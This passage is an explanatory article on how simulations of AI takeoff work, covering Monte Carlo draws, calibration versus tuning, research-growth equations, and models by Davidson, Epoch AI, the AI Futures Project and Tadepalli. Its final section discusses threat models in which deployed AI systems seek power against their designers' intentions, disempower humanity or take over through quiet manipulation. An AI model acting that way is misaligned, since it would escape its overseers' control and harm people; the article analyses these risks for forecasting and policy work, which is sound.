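# Simulating AI takeoff: how to tell whether the outcome distributions rest on real mechanisms or on tuned parameters

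## What do these simulations compute, and what does their output mean?

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from automating part of AI research to far exceeding human experts. It could be short because AI systems that help with AI research speed up the development of better systems, which help more. No one has observed a complete takeoff, so researchers estimate how long one would last, or whether it would end well, by writing equations or rules for the process and running them on a computer, usually thousands of times. They publish the distribution of results, for example as a median date or the percentage of runs that ended in catastrophe.

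People now cite these numbers in policy arguments. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to develop its successors. A day later, Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reported that in simulations by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the wait delayed the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months. He described the group's figures as highly uncertain medians of wide distributions. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same group's model to estimate the delay to a later milestone, superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far beyond the best humans. Its title gives no range. How far to trust such a figure depends on how the simulation produced it.

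### Where a takeoff starts and stops

Modellers disagree about when takeoff starts and ends. The classic definition runs from artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as a human in every area, to superintelligence. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, calls both terms slippery. In Tom Davidson's framework for the funder Open Philanthropy, takeoff instead begins when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and ends when it could automate all of them.

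*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) compares two older definitions of takeoff speed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measures the time from human-level to superintelligent AI, so that a "fast" takeoff lasts minutes to days and a "slow" one decades or centuries. The AI researcher Paul Christiano uses economic growth, and calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over four years before it ever doubles in one. If a company's AI improved enormously inside the laboratory before anyone outside could use it, takeoff might be fast by Bostrom's definition before economic statistics showed any change. A "two-year takeoff" may therefore be a different event in different models, and comparing their results requires checking how each defines takeoff.

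### Form, parameters and draws

Any such model has a form, which is its equations and rules, and a set of parameters, which are numbers it needs but does not produce, such as the yearly growth of the computing power available to AI developers. The choice of form can matter as much as any number. For example, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the software tasks that AI can complete, and forecasters extrapolate the trend. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports that people disagree strongly about whether the curve should be exponential or steeper, and that this can lead to "vastly different predictions".

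Monte Carlo simulation handles parameters whose values are unknown. The modeller chooses an input distribution for each parameter, which is a range of values with weights. The computer draws one value from each distribution, runs the equations and records the outcome. It repeats this many times with new draws, then tabulates the outcomes. Measurement scientists use the same procedure, and JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), an international guide to measurement uncertainty, describes it as the propagation of probability distributions through a mathematical model.

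The simulations propagate input distributions through equations without adding any observations of the world. The output therefore rests on measurements only to the extent that the inputs do and the equations are right. If the inputs are guesses, the output is a guess too, though it may look like a finding when plotted as a smooth curve.

In an agent-based model, the modeller programs separate actors, such as labs or states, with rules of behaviour and lets them interact. *Social network analysis and agent-based modeling in social epidemiology* attributes the appeal of these models to emergence, in which large-scale patterns arise that no one wrote into any single agent. *Bridging material culture networks and social networks in archaeology* likewise stresses that the end result is not preprogrammed. Emergent results can surprise the modeller, but they still follow from the rules, the starting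 conditions and the random draws. If an arms race emerges among simulated labs, it shows what the rules imply, but finding out whether real labs follow those rules takes separate evidence. The archaeology paper acknowledges that such models cannot replace empirical data. It says they are useful because they force researchers to state assumptions that a narrative can leave out.

### A toy model of takeoff

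A very small model makes all this visible. Suppose that AI capability, in whatever unit, has to double ten times for takeoff to be complete. The first doubling takes 12 months, and each later one takes *b* times as long as the one before. The total time in months is then

12 × (1 + *b* + *b*² + … + *b*⁹) = 12 × (1 − *b*¹⁰) / (1 − *b*),

for any *b* other than 1. If *b* is exactly 1, every doubling takes a year and takeoff takes ten.

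With *b* = 0.7 the doublings speed up. The tenth takes about two weeks, and the whole takeoff lasts about 39 months. With *b* = 1.2 research gets harder faster than AI gets better at it, the tenth doubling alone takes over five years, and the total is about 312 months, or 26 years. (Both values echo ones that the AI Futures Project has published for successive versions of its own model.)

Suppose the modeller does not know *b* and draws it from a log-normal distribution, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a median of 1.2 and a log standard deviation of 0.6. In about 38% of draws, *b* falls below 1 and progress accelerates. A colleague who reads the same thin evidence a little differently might put the median at 0.9, in which case progress accelerates in about 57% of draws. A third modeller might keep the median at 1.2 but be more confident in it and halve the spread.

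| Median of *b* | Log standard deviation | Share of draws that accelerate | Median length of takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.6 | 38% | 312 months |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 57% | 78 months |
| 1.2 | 0.3 | 27% | 312 months |

So the conclusion changes from "acceleration is unlikely" to "acceleration is more likely than not" without any change to the equations. The 38% is the portion of the chosen bell curve that lies below 1, so anyone can look it up in a table of the normal distribution without running a simulation. Large models need a computer because they combine many inputs in ways that no table covers, but their results follow from the chosen distributions in the same way.

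The 12-month first doubling time is arbitrary. If it were six months instead, every duration in the table would halve, but the share of accelerating draws would stay the same because it depends only on *b*. Disagreement between modellers about *b* can change both the durations and the share.

Some of the toy model's output comes from its form. Under the original distribution, a quarter of the draws give a takeoff of more than four centuries, because *b* stays fixed through all ten doublings and nothing outside the loop, such as a growing stock of chips, speeds up progress. With *b* = 0.7, the model would fit an infinite number of doublings into 40 months, which no physical process does. Adding chip growth or a ceiling on capability would change both tails of the distribution of takeoff lengths, even with the same input distribution for *b*.

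### Calibration and tuning

One way to choose *b* is calibration, which means setting parameters so that the model reproduces chosen target numbers. If the first doubling took 12 months and the second took 10, the calibrated value is 10/12, or about 0.83. The targets may be measurements or someone's judgement, and the calibration is no better than its targets.

Tuning is choosing parameter values or a model form because the output looks right. A modeller who gets 26 years, finds that absurd, and lowers the median of *b* until the answer feels reasonable has tuned the model. So has one who checks the code for bugs only when the result is surprising, even if they don't mean to tune it. Tuned and calibrated values look the same in a table of parameters, so a reader can tell them apart only if the modeller kept a record of how they were chosen. Tuning is sometimes reasonable, because an expert's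 sense that an output is absurd can be good evidence against a model. But the tuned output then reflects what the expert already thought, so it isn't further evidence for that view.

A recent case is closer to calibration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used a METR report on Anthropic's rate of progress to estimate that AI was speeding up that progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of the group's input distributions had assigned a probability of under 4% to a speed-up that large by November 2026. The forecasters kept their model but discarded the runs that did not match the new estimate. In the remaining runs, the median arrival date for AI that can replace a company's human researchers is February 2027. The date moved later when they also required the runs to match a lower speed-up in May 2026.

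Filtering like this is a legitimate way to use evidence, but it has two weaknesses here. First, METR's estimate was imprecise. METR put Anthropic's overall pace at about double the historical rate and would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Second, a result in the outer 4% of a distribution may mean that the model's parameters were wrong or that its structure was, and filtering can correct only the parameters. The group later looked for structural faults too, but reached no firm conclusions.

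### Chance and ignorance

In the toy model, the computer picks *b* at random, and a given *b* always produces the same run. Many agent-based models also draw random numbers during the run, so with identical inputs a simulated lab might make its breakthrough in March in one run and in June in the next. A published percentage can therefore combine this randomness with the modeller's uncertainty about the real world.

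Simulated outcomes can vary because of chance or because the modeller is uncertain about the world, and the two call for different responses. Suppose one modeller is certain that catastrophe has a 5% chance of striking in each of ten years, so it strikes in about 40% of runs. A second modeller thinks catastrophe is either certain or impossible, and gives a 40% weight to its being certain. Both report "catastrophe in 40% of runs". If the first modeller is right about the yearly 5%, further research cannot improve that figure, while one decisive discovery would move the second modeller's to 0% or 100%. To separate the two sources, a modeller can hold every parameter fixed and rerun the simulation with new random numbers, so that any remaining spread is due to chance.

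### What more runs buy

Running a simulation more times reduces its sampling error but doesn't add evidence about how AI will progress. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) found a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress in 49% of 200,000 draws. The paper warns that this share is not the probability of such an acceleration. The sampling error of a share *p* over *n* independent draws is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, or about 0.1 percentage points here. Four times as many draws would halve that error.

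This sampling error measures only how far the tabulated 49% might be from the share that infinitely many draws from the same inputs would give. It does not measure whether the inputs are right. In the toy model, moving the median of *b* from 1.2 to 0.9 shifts the share by 19 percentage points, well over a hundred times the sampling error at 200,000 draws. More runs help with rare outcomes, since a thousand draws will probably miss an event that occurs once in ten thousand, but beyond that they only reduce the sampling error further.

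### From a share of draws to a probability

The share of simulation draws with a given outcome is that outcome's real-world probability only if the model's structure is right and the input distributions weight each value by how likely it is. In *Escape from model-land*, Thompson and Smith (2019) urge modellers in general to distinguish "model-land" quantities from real-world ones, and argue that decisions are more robust when they are based on estimates of the real-world quantities.

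It is still reasonable to read the share as the probability that someone should assign to the outcome if they believe the equations and the input distributions. Calculating it by simulation is useful because people are bad at combining six uncertain quantities in their heads. But the result is that person's own probability, and it is only as credible as their judgment. This reading also requires a modeller who believes the equations, and few consider theirs more than a rough sketch.

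In *Escape from Model Land*, Thompson (2025) says we can gain confidence in a model by checking it against data or by judging whether its assumptions will continue to hold. Checking against data can be enough when a model interpolates between things already observed, but when it extrapolates, confidence rests on expert judgement of the assumptions. A simulation that runs from today's AI to superintelligence extrapolates far beyond what has been observed, so a good record on past data is not enough to justify confidence in its output.

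Experts' judgements differ, and a small example from November 2026 illustrates how much that can matter. In *AI Takeoff*, the blogger ronbodkin (2026) built a model derived from the AI Futures Project's and split "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, into two parts. One part, judging whether a good test score reflects real value, improves by only half a standard deviation for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. The argument for this low rate is that a skill so hard to measure is also hard to train. Using it instead of the original rate of three standard deviations delays the arrival of AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually everything from June 2027 to February 2029.

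The twenty-month difference therefore depends on one assumption about which informed people disagree. Both versions put the milestone before 2030, but they derive from the same earlier model and use its fixed projection of computing power, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent models would be. Independent checks are scarce. Sarma and colleagues report that no one has systematically and independently replicated either of two influential earlier models, Davidson's and one that estimated AI's computing needs by comparison with the human brain.

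Readers of any published simulation should ask which features of its output would stay the same if another modeller made different but equally defensible choices. In the toy model, the 38% and the 26 years would change, but the tipping point at *b* = 1 would stay the same for every modeller who accepts that each doubling takes a fixed multiple of the time the last one took.

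## How do the models turn AI research automation into a speed of takeoff?

The toy model assumed a value for *b*, the ratio between the length of one doubling and the length of the next. Published models derive a similar quantity from an equation economists use for technological progress. In that equation, research effort raises the level of technology, but each advance makes the next one harder to find. Once AI does AI research, better AI also supplies more research effort. Progress speeds up if this extra effort outpaces the growing difficulty, and slows down if it does not.

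### The growth equation and *r*

Let *A* be the level of AI software and *R* the amount of research effort. The equation, in the form that Tadepalli uses, goes back to work by the economist Charles Jones in 1995:

d*A*/d*t* = δ × *R*^λ × *A*^(1−β)

The constant δ only sets the units. The exponent λ lies between 0 and 1 and accounts for duplicated work. If λ is below 1, twice as many researchers make less than twice as much progress. The exponent β is positive and measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Some easy gains in AI are already gone. For example, developers can remove duplicated text from their training data only once.

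Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of the technology:

*g* = δ × *R*^λ × *A*^(−β)

With a fixed research effort, *g* falls as *A* rises. Economists call such models semi-endogenous, because research inside the model drives progress, but steady growth continues only if something keeps adding researchers. Suppose research effort grows at a constant rate *g*_R and technology also settles at a constant rate. Then the two changing factors in the equation must cancel, so λ*g*_R = β*g*, and

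*g* = (λ/β) × *g*_R.

The ratio λ/β is the returns to software research, *r*, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so *R* rises in proportion to *A*. Putting this into the growth equation makes *g* proportional to *A*^(λ−β). The growth rate therefore rises with each improvement if λ is greater than β, which is the same as *r* > 1. At *r* = 1 growth is exponential, and below 1 software keeps improving but its growth rate falls.

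This also yields the *b* of the toy model. If one counts doublings of research output, *R*^λ, each takes

*b* = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the one before. An *r* of 0.79 gives a *b* of 1.2, an *r* of 1.25 gives 0.87, and an *r* of 2 gives 0.71. However large *r* gets, *b* stays above 0.5.

The derivation assumes that AI does all the research, that research needs only labour and that *r* never changes. The published models differ mainly in which of these assumptions they drop.

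### The Full Takeoff Model: a distance and a speed

*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (Davidson, 2023) drops the assumption of full automation and simulates the period before it. Computing power and algorithms have since improved faster than Davidson expected, so the model's dates are outdated, but later modellers still use its structure.

The model measures progress by the effective compute in the largest training run, which is the number of arithmetic operations times the efficiency of the algorithms. Davidson first estimated how much effective compute a developer would need to train AI that could do every cognitive task. His median was 10³⁶ operations with 2020 algorithms, roughly 300 billion times as many as in a training run already completed. His best guess was that AI able to do 20% of those tasks would need 10,000 times less, though he thought anything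 from 10 to 100 million times less was plausible. He called this ratio the effective FLOP gap (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation), and takeoff in the model is the time it takes to cross that gap.

Effective compute in the largest run is software efficiency multiplied by the computing power that a dollar buys and the dollars that developers spend on the run. The speed of crossing is therefore the sum of the growth rates of these three factors. The growth equation governs the first two. For software, Davidson's *r* was 1.25. He assumed that cumulative spending on software research would grow by 25% a year once investors "wake up" to AI's potential, which he assumed would happen when 6% of tasks had been automated. Human effort alone would then improve software by 1.25 × 25%, or about 31%, a year.

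AI then adds to this effort. If it has automated a share *x* of research tasks, the human researchers can move to the remaining ones, which multiplies research output by at least 1/(1 − *x*). AI can also do its own tasks in much greater volume than people did, but the tasks that still need people limit the benefit. With Davidson's best guess for the strength of that bottleneck, the multiplier cannot exceed 1/(1 − *x*)³. Automating half the tasks therefore speeds up research by a factor of two to eight, and automating three quarters by a factor of four to 64. The faster research raises effective compute, which automates more tasks. In the model, automation also raises economic output, which makes more money available for chips.

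Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy adds these mechanisms one at a time, which shows what each contributes. In a simple calculation with rising human investment and no automation, effective compute grows about threefold a year and crosses the gap in eight years. The full simulation, which includes further bottlenecks, takes about 12 years without automation and about five with it.

*An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* presents simulations that Epoch AI, a research group, then ran with 10,000 random draws of the inputs. Davidson had given each input a conservative, a best-guess and an aggressive value. Epoch AI drew half the values between the conservative value and the best guess, and half between the best guess and the aggressive value. It also made some inputs rise and fall together. Davidson thought he had probably overstated these correlations, which would make extreme results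 too common.

The median takeoff in these draws was 2.9 years, compared with five years in the best-guess run. One reason is that the modellers rejected draws implying that the AI of the time could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research and development. Combining an easily trained full AI with a wide gap would imply this, so the rule removed many draws with wide gaps and lowered the median gap from 10,000-fold to about 2,000-fold. The draws also allowed for AI research being easier to automate than the rest of the economy, in which case AI is already speeding up its own development considerably when takeoff begins.

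| Percentile of takeoff length | Median training requirement 10³⁶ | Median training requirement 10³¹ |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 years | 0.5 years |
| 50th | 2.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 90th | 12.5 years | 6.1 years |

These figures cover only runs that reach full automation by 2100. About one in ten runs in the main set does not, and leaving those out makes takeoff look shorter.

Takeoffs of under a year depend heavily on spending. If the gap is narrow and the largest training run still uses a small share of the world's chips, a developer can cross most of the gap by buying or renting more chips. The lower training requirement in the table shortens takeoff because it leaves less room for a wide gap and more room to increase spending. In slow runs, the gap is wide and training requirements are high, so developers have already used up the quick gains from spending when takeoff begins. Davidson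 found it hard to make takeoff last more than ten years without assuming that full automation would have needed at least 10³⁸ operations with 2020 algorithms.

Davidson used the simulation as his main guide only up to full automation. He thought that superintelligence would probably follow within a year of that point, because AI labour would have increased the research effort on software more than tenfold. He also adjusted the simulated distribution by eye. He added about ten percentage points to the chance of a takeoff of under a year, mostly to allow for a sudden jump in capability, and generally lengthened takeoff by about 30% to allow for delays that the model leaves out.

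### GATE: investment that responds to expected profit

In the Full Takeoff Model, investment grows at rates that Davidson chose in advance. Epoch AI made investment respond to its expected payoff in *GATE* (2025), a model of the whole economy. A single imaginary planner divides output between consumption, ordinary capital, chips and research to maximise the value of consumption over time. Computing power automates tasks, automation raises output, and the planner can invest the extra output in more computing power. Ryan Greenblatt, an outside reviewer, thought GATE modelled this route from AI revenue to new chip factories better than earlier models had.

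Because the planner foresees the profits from automation, it invests long before they arrive. Epoch AI's announcement of the model, *GATE* (2025), reported that investment in computing power might exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times its level at the time. In the model, annual economic growth during automation rose to between 2 and 20 times its recent average of about 3%. The costs of rapidly building capacity slow the process, as do tasks that remain hard to automate. An optional module makes investors uncertain about how much computing power automation requires, which should discourage large early investments.

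However, foresight leads the planner to spend 20% of world output on AI development immediately under the default inputs, or nearly $20 trillion a year. Epoch AI called this unrealistic and advised against reading the model's outputs as precise predictions. The model also assumes that AI can eventually do any task, given enough computing power and innovation, so it can't be used to test whether full automation is possible, only to estimate how soon the economy would pay for it. Once AI can do every task, the planner has no reason to keep training and stops, which makes the model a poor guide to the later part of takeoff.

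### Davidson and Houlden: software alone, after full automation

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), a paper for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson and Thomas Houlden start with AI that can fully automate AI research, which is where GATE becomes unreliable. They hold computing power constant and estimate how far software improvements alone could go. Their model is close to the bare derivation of *r* > 1, with an initial jump and a ceiling added.

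The simulation depends on three uncertain inputs. The first is how much software progress speeds up when the automated researchers start work. The paper's estimate is 2 to 32 times the recent pace, with a central value of 8. The second is *r*, which ranges from 0.4 to 3.6, with a central value of 1.2 based on the record of computer vision. The third is how much more efficient software can become before it reaches its limits, roughly 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. As software approaches those limits, the returns to research shrink and progress slows.

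Davidson and Houlden estimated a probability of about 60% that the explosion would produce more than three years' worth of AI progress, at the recent pace, in less than one year, and about 20% that it would produce more than ten years' worth in that time.

The fastest runs combine a large initial speed-up with an *r* well above 1 and a distant ceiling. If *r* is below 1, the initial speed-up fades, although a 32-fold speed-up can still produce several years' worth of progress first. At the central *r* of 1.2, progress accelerates only mildly, and each doubling of research output takes about 0.89 times as long as the one before.

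As in the toy model, the input range fixes the share of accelerating runs in advance. If every doubling of *r* between 0.4 and 3.6 is equally likely, 58% of draws fall above 1.

### The AI Futures Model: coding, then research taste

Davidson and Houlden count improvements in AI as additional AI workers. The AI Futures Project considers this an unnatural unit, because a better researcher is not the same as many mediocre ones. Its December 2025 model centers on research taste, which it measures by how much value a researcher gets from each experiment.

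The simulation has three stages, which all use the same equations. In the first, AI learns to code. The forecasters extrapolate METR's trend in task length and guess what length would correspond to an "automated coder", AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff. The extrapolated trend can slow down if computing power and the human workforce grow more slowly, or speed up if AI accelerates its own development.

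Automating coding makes experiments faster to set up, but the company still needs chips to run them, so the supply of chips increasingly limits progress as coding labour becomes abundant. In the second stage, further acceleration therefore depends increasingly on choosing better experiments. This stage ends when an AI's taste in experiments matches that of the best human researcher, at which point AI can do all of the research. In the third stage, AI improves itself until it reaches either superintelligence or the limits of intelligence. The model defines superintelligence as an AI that exceeds the best humans by twice as much as they exceed the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

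Three quantities determine *b* in the third stage:

- how much more value a top researcher gets from each experiment than a median one (the 99.9th percentile gets about 3.7 times as much in the default settings);
- how far AI climbs this scale of skill as effective compute grows;
- how quickly ideas for better software get harder to find.

Together, the first two give the number of times that taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute, *m*. The third is β from the growth equation. If better taste is the only thing that speeds up research, then

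*b* = 2^(β/*m* − 1).

This is the earlier formula with *m*/β in place of *r*. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, had median inputs of 0.315 for β and 0.248 for *m*, which give a *b* of 1.2.

The uncertainty around that median was wide. In 38% of runs, *b* was below 1, which meant that improvements in taste alone were enough to make progress accelerate. In 17%, it was below 0.7, roughly the value in the group's earlier takeoff model, which accompanied its *AI 2027* scenario. The estimate rose from 0.7 to 1.2 mostly because the group lowered its estimate of how quickly AI's taste improves.

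A *b* above 1 does not necessarily mean a slow takeoff here, because the simulation includes growth in the number of chips and further gains in coding, which the formula leaves out. Of Lifland's runs, 26% went from automated coding to superintelligence within a year and 43% within three years. The fastest usually had a *b* below 1. In slow runs, AI's taste improves too little to offset the growing difficulty of research, and the company has to wait for more chips.

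The model also makes a fast takeoff more likely when takeoff starts early. Among runs in which AI could do the work of a company's coders by 2027, 35% had a lower *b* than the earlier model, about double the share among all runs. This link comes partly from the modellers' assumption that coding skill and research taste improve at correlated rates.

The model gave a 43% chance of getting from automated coding to superintelligence within three years. Lifland raised this to 60%, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy. The group said that only some of the model's inputs were grounded in data and that the rest were intuitive guesses.

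### Tadepalli: two conditions that must both hold

Tadepalli starts from a similar objection to treating all researchers as interchangeable. The standard growth equation implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model avoids this by splitting research into many complementary tasks, so that great speed at some cannot fully make up for slowness at the rest.

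AI can then improve in two ways. Capability, α, is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency, ν, is how much work a unit of computing power produces on those tasks. Both rise with the level of technology:

α = 1 − *A*^(−μ)

ν = *c* × *A*^η

Here μ and η are constants that set how fast each improves, and *c* sets the units. Let *L* be the fixed number of human researchers and *Z* the fixed stock of chips that run AI researchers. Two ceilings then limit total research output:

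*R* ≤ *L* + ν*Z*

*R* ≤ *L* / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

The first is the total supply of human and AI labour, which keeps growing only if efficiency does. The second is what the research effort could achieve with unlimited AI labour, given that people must still do the remaining tasks. The number σ, between 0 and 1, measures how well one task can substitute for another.

Suppose AI becomes ever cheaper to run but learns few new tasks. Research then waits for the people doing the rest, a problem that economists call the Baumol effect. If AI instead learns new tasks but becomes no cheaper to run, the same chips have to cover more tasks and the number of AI researchers does not grow. In the long run research output follows whichever ceiling rises more slowly. Acceleration therefore requires two inequalities to hold at once:

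*r*_E = λη/β > 1

*r*_C = λμ / ((1 − σ)β) > 1

Because the technology level *A* has no natural unit, nobody can measure η, μ or β on its own. Tadepalli replaces them with ratios of growth rates that researchers have estimated:

*r*_E = *g*_ν / *g*_R

*r*_C = *k* × *s* × *g*_h / ((1 − σ) × *g*_R)

These use six inputs. The growth rates are in natural-log units per year, in which 0.69 means one doubling a year.

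| Input | Baseline | Range | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| *g*_ν, growth of efficiency on a fixed task | 0.92 | 0.42–2.02 | log-normal |
| *g*_R, growth of research staff | 0.86 | 0.64–1.15 | log-uniform |
| *g*_h, growth of the time horizon | 1.93 | 1.57–2.36 | log-normal |
| *s*, share of that growth due to software | 0.46 | 0.31–0.71 | uniform |
| *k*, how quickly work thins out at longer task lengths | 1.31 | 0.52–1.87 | log-uniform |
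| σ, substitution between tasks | 0.61 | 0.00–0.83 | uniform |

The time horizon is the length of task that AI completes in 50% of attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. To convert the horizon into a share of automated research, the model assumes that AI can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it. With a *k* of 1.31, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still do.

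At the baseline values, *r*_E is 1.07 and *r*_C is 3.45, so both conditions hold, though the efficiency condition only barely does. Tadepalli sampled the six inputs independently in 200,000 draws. The efficiency condition held in 56% of draws and the capability condition in 85%. Both held in 49% of draws, which count as a software intelligence explosion. Only the efficiency condition failed in 37% of draws, only the capability condition failed in 7%, and both failed in the remaining 7%.

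Efficiency was the tighter limit in 80% of draws. This finding is more robust than the 49% because it depends only on which of the two ratios is lower. The growth of research staff appears in both denominators, so an error in it doesn't change which is lower. The finding still relies on the other five inputs and on the assumption that task length is what keeps AI from doing a task. The choice of distributions also affects the capability result. The median *r*_C across the draws was 2.01, against a baseline of 3.45, partly because the ranges for *k* and σ are centred below their baseline values.

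An explosion in this model can be very gradual. If the lower of the two ratios is 1.07, each doubling of cumulative research eventually raises the growth rate of technology by only about 5%. If that ratio is 2.21, the top of the 95% interval, the same doubling more than doubles the growth rate. Both draws count equally towards the 49%, and neither gives a takeoff length in months or years.

Fast and slow runs also have different causes in Tadepalli's model than in the AI Futures Model. Tadepalli counts AI that surpasses the best human researchers at a task only as an efficiency gain on that task, and so leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman taste. The model also omits computing power for experiments, and limits on it could prevent an explosion even when both conditions hold. AI never automates all of the research in this model, while Davidson and Houlden assume it already has.

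### Comparing the outputs

The shares of accelerating draws in the last three models (58%, 38% and 49%) refer to different events, so averaging them would not give a better estimate of any of them. The 58% is the share of draws in which software progress accelerates once AI does all the research and before any ceiling matters. The 38% is the share in which better taste alone is enough for acceleration, without extra chips or better coding. The 49% is the share in which progress accelerates while people remain at least partly involved in the research.

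The models also share some inputs, which makes any agreement between them weaker evidence. For example, Tadepalli took the baseline for σ from GATE and, like the AI Futures Project, used METR's time horizons.

| Model | Period or event | Main output | Important omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model (2023) | From AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them | Median 2.9 years; 10th to 90th percentile 0.8 to 12.5 years | Training data, delays in deployment, sudden jumps in capability |
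| *GATE* (2025) | The economy during automation | Growth 2 to 20 times the recent average | Training data, progress in other technologies, the need for robots |
| Davidson and Houlden (2025) | Software progress after full automation of AI research | About 60% chance of over three years' progress in under one year | Growth in computing power, the period before full automation |
| AI Futures Model (December 2025, Lifland's inputs) | From automated coding to superintelligence | Under one year in 26% of runs, under three years in 43%; *b* below 1 in 38% | Automation of chip production and the wider economy, data bottlenecks |
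| Tadepalli (2026) | Whether software progress becomes self-sustaining | Acceleration in 49% of draws; no duration | Computing power for experiments, superhuman research taste, full automation |

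## How do the models get from takeoff to catastrophe or a good outcome?

The growth equations determine how long takeoff lasts, but they don't model catastrophe. The modeller has to add a rule for how a catastrophe happens and how its likelihood depends on the speed of takeoff. This rule has less evidence behind it than any other part of the models, because there is no record of past AI takeovers from which to estimate a rate.

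Some modellers multiply the probabilities of the steps that lead to catastrophe. Others let risk build up as time passes or as AI advances. A few leave catastrophe out and treat economic growth as the outcome.

### Chains of probabilities

Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, split the path to catastrophe into six steps, all of which have to happen by 2070. The AI systems involved make plans, understand what power over people would let them do, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as hacking or political strategy. Carlsmith estimated the probability of each step assuming all the earlier steps had happened.

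The forecasting organisation Good Judgment later asked superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) about the same steps. Carlsmith published their median answers from May 2023 in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*.

| Step, given all the earlier ones | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 80% |
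| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power against their designers' intentions but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| The power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
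| This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product of the six | 5% | 0.2% |

The product depends heavily on the values chosen for the steps. Carlsmith got about 1% with low-end values and about 40% with high-end values. By May 2022, Carlsmith's overall estimate had risen from 5% to more than 10%.

Critics of this method argue that multiplying the probabilities of many steps makes the final estimate too low. One reason is that people find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps have happened. If AI has already caused a trillion dollars of damage despite efforts to prevent it, control is probably difficult in that world, and the next step should be judged more likely. A forecaster who judges each step from today's point of view will miss this. People are also reluctant to give very high probabilities. Someone who never goes above 95% for any step cannot give a six-step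 argument more than 74%, or a twelve-step argument more than 54%, however good the argument is.

Carlsmith lists both problems and adds that the product is a lower bound, because catastrophe could happen without all six steps. For example, a laboratory might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, with no strong incentive. But using fewer steps can hide how many things must all go wrong.

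The superforecasters' answers give a rough idea of how much the method affects the estimate. Their estimate for the whole chain was 1%, five times the product of their medians for the individual steps. Part of that gap may be an artefact, because the product of a group's medians does not generally equal the median of its members' products. On a differently worded question, they gave a 40% chance that AGI arrives by 2070 and, if it does, a 6% chance that out-of-control AGI causes an existential catastrophe by 2200. Together these imply at least a 2.4% chance of such a catastrophe, though over a much longer period.

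The chain has no step for takeoff speed. Carlsmith argues that rapid progress would leave less time to notice and correct failures, but readers have to put their own numbers on this effect. Someone who thought the disempowerment step was 60% likely in a fast takeoff and 25% likely in a slow one, and kept Carlsmith's other figures, would get overall probabilities of about 8% and 3%, a difference due entirely to their own judgement.

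### MTAIR's linked modules

*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of the Modelling Transformative AI Risk project (MTAIR), describes a network of questions about takeoff speed whose answers feed into later modules on how AI might fail. The network predicts an intelligence explosion through software if improvements do not become steeply harder, there is no ceiling just above human level, and progress depends more on intelligence than on slow physical processes. In that case, economic growth accelerates along with AI. Otherwise, growth settles at a new, faster rate, which the modellers estimate mainly from the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

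Two takeoffs of equal length can carry different risks, because the failure modules also receive outputs other than speed, such as whether one project is far ahead or many have comparable AI. A sudden jump in capability favours a single leader because one project makes the jump first, whereas an intelligence explosion could in principle advance all projects together.

The links in the network represent probabilistic influence, which need not be causal. For instance, short timelines raise the estimated chance that few breakthroughs remain, although an early date cannot reduce the number remaining. Readers can use such a network to estimate what else is likely if they learn that takeoff will be fast. To predict the effects of a government deliberately slowing takeoff, the modellers would have to establish which links are causal.

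*A model based approach to AI existential risk* presents MTAIR's later Monte Carlo version of Carlsmith's chain. One expert may answer a question with 15% and another with 80%, so the modellers added a second distribution to represent disagreement between experts. This is better than averaging the two answers to 47.5%, which neither expert believes, but the model still takes the chain's six steps as given.

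Participants in a workshop on the model questioned its steps. AI might take over through quiet manipulation, or because people willingly put it in charge, without ever causing $1 trillion in damage. The later probabilities are hard to judge because well-behaved AI might already be helping with defence when a dangerous system appears. Rapid change could also ruin society even if no AI system seeks power. The participants thought the chain leaned towards optimism, because humanity survives if any one step doesn't happen. They did not want to replace it with a chain in which humanity must succeed at every step, since that would lean towards pessimism.

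### Hazard per month or per advance

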